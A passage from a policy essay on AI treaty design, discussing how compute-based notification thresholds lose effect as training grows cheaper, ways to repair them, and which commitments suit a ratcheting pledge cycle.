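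This doubt matters even more for a cap on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate if developers stop increasing their compute, however good their methods become. A cap might therefore slow the trend that makes it less effective. A duty to notify lets developers keep increasing their compute, so the past is a better guide to how fast it will lose its effect.

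### Repairing the threshold

Shorter cycles are the simplest fix. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, a threshold that Parties reset every five years is 100,000 times too high just before each renewal. With yearly resets it would be at most 10 times too high, and with resets every two months about 1.5 times. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for both shorter intervals, one with a yearly meeting of states in Geneva and another with revisions as often as "every couple of months". Scher and colleagues propose conferences every three years, which would be far too slow by themselves, but they accept that the interval may need shortening.

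Governments needed more than a year to prepare their climate pledges, but a single compute threshold is much simpler than a national energy plan. A technical body could revise it quickly if governments delegated the power. If the parties could meet only once a year, they could instead set the threshold low enough to allow for a year of progress. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of the year would still cover the targeted capability at the end, though developers would have to report more harmless training runs.

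Even yearly reviews could miss a sudden acceleration. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a period in which AI speeds up AI research. In its full-speed scenario, the capability index takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and about 3 more to cover the rest. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why a review schedule that suits steady progress may fail when progress accelerates.

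Automatic adjustment would lower the threshold by a set factor each year unless the Parties agreed to stop it. Governments that benefit from delay would then have to win support for keeping the old number, instead of only having to block a new one. The Montreal Protocol's reduction schedules have a similar effect. The right factor is hard to choose. If the threshold falls tenfold a year but the requirement falls only threefold, after three years the threshold is 37 times lower than necessary. If the requirement falls fiftyfold a year, the threshold is 125 times too high. A technical body would have to correct the rate regularly, within bounds that governments had set in advance.

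A threshold based on capability would avoid these calculations, because its meaning would not change if developers needed fewer operations to reach it. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Tests on finished models also have limits. The British AI safety institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A false alarm of this kind does little harm if it only leads to a report, but a great deal if it triggers a ban.

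Parties could combine the two measures, using the number of operations to decide which training runs developers must announce beforehand, then using the test results to decide whether that threshold should change. A developer might not try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, so outsiders would need to repeat some of the tests.

An early review after a serious incident could also help when the next scheduled review is too far away. Scholefield and colleagues recommend incident reporting partly because they suspect that governments and the public may act only on evidence of concrete harm. But Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep restrictions in place could cause incidents deliberately. A year without incidents is also weak evidence that stronger models would be safe. For the worst risks, the first incident could come after the release of a model that can't be withdrawn.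 Near misses and alarming test results should therefore be able to trigger a review too.

A binding common minimum would address a different weakness, which is that each Party can choose an easy threshold. Such a minimum increased cooperation in the laboratory, and a few leading AI states may find it easier to agree on one than nearly 200 emitters would. But a common threshold of 10²⁶ would erode as fast as a national one, so a minimum also needs one of the other fixes.

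For the notification pledge, the best combination is probably automatic yearly tightening that a technical body can correct, with capability tests and early reviews as a check. This would not work indefinitely. If the computation needed for the capability in the example falls tenfold each year, it would reach 10²² operations after four years. If it falls threefold each year, that would take a little over eight years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform that many operations in around a week. Governments would then have to collect notices from thousands of small laboratories and companies, or find another way to control the risk.

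### Commitments that suit a ratchet cycle

The cycle works best for commitments that are useful even when others do not match them:

| Commitment | Value if a major rival does not join | What could rise from round to round |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on training runs and safeguards | Considerable | Coverage, detail and speed |
| Testing by outsiders | Considerable | Range of risks, access to models |
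| Sharing incidents | Considerable | Number of contributors, speed of warning |
| Holding back from a dangerous capability | Small, apart from gaining time | Strictness, but only if rivals follow |

If one company discovers that criminals can get around a common safeguard, its report helps every company that uses the same safeguard, including those that report nothing. A country can also start with a modest reporting duty and expand it after learning from the first round. Mistakes do little harm, because the country can replace a badly designed form the following year.

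A ratchet on reporting could still cause problems. Detailed reports can reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and notice of a large training run might push a rival to start its own. Companies may report only what flatters them. A rule against reporting less could also lead them to promise little at first, as participants in the laboratory games did. These problems call for confidential channels and permission to drop requirements that prove useless. They do not seem serious enough to justify letting reporting duties expire, because governments would then have less information just as they were negotiating what should come next.

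A pledge cycle is poorly suited to mutual limits between rivals. If the United States unilaterally promised to train smaller models each year, China would gain relative strength with every round, and a rule against weakening pledges would prevent the United States from loosening its own in response. Each side would want its restraint to depend on the other's. The two governments would also have to negotiate inspections, what counts as a violation and how quickly either could leave. They would probably also need a way to adjust the limits later without ratifying a new treaty.

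Supporters of pledges can reply that rivals may never reach such a negotiation without some practice. Even Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to their ban, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration and limited information sharing, followed by yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of major training runs. These early stages look much like the commitments that suit a ratchet cycle. Chip registers and training notices would also give negotiators figures needed to set a cap.

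The experiments on pledges give little reason to expect that success with easy tasks will build trust for hard ones, and time may be short. Barnett argues that chips are spreading and methods improving in ways that could make later limits unenforceable, perhaps without anyone noticing when that point has passed. If Barnett is right, a government that wants the option of a cap would have to negotiate verification while the first reports were still coming in, rather than wait for several five-year rounds of reporting to finish.
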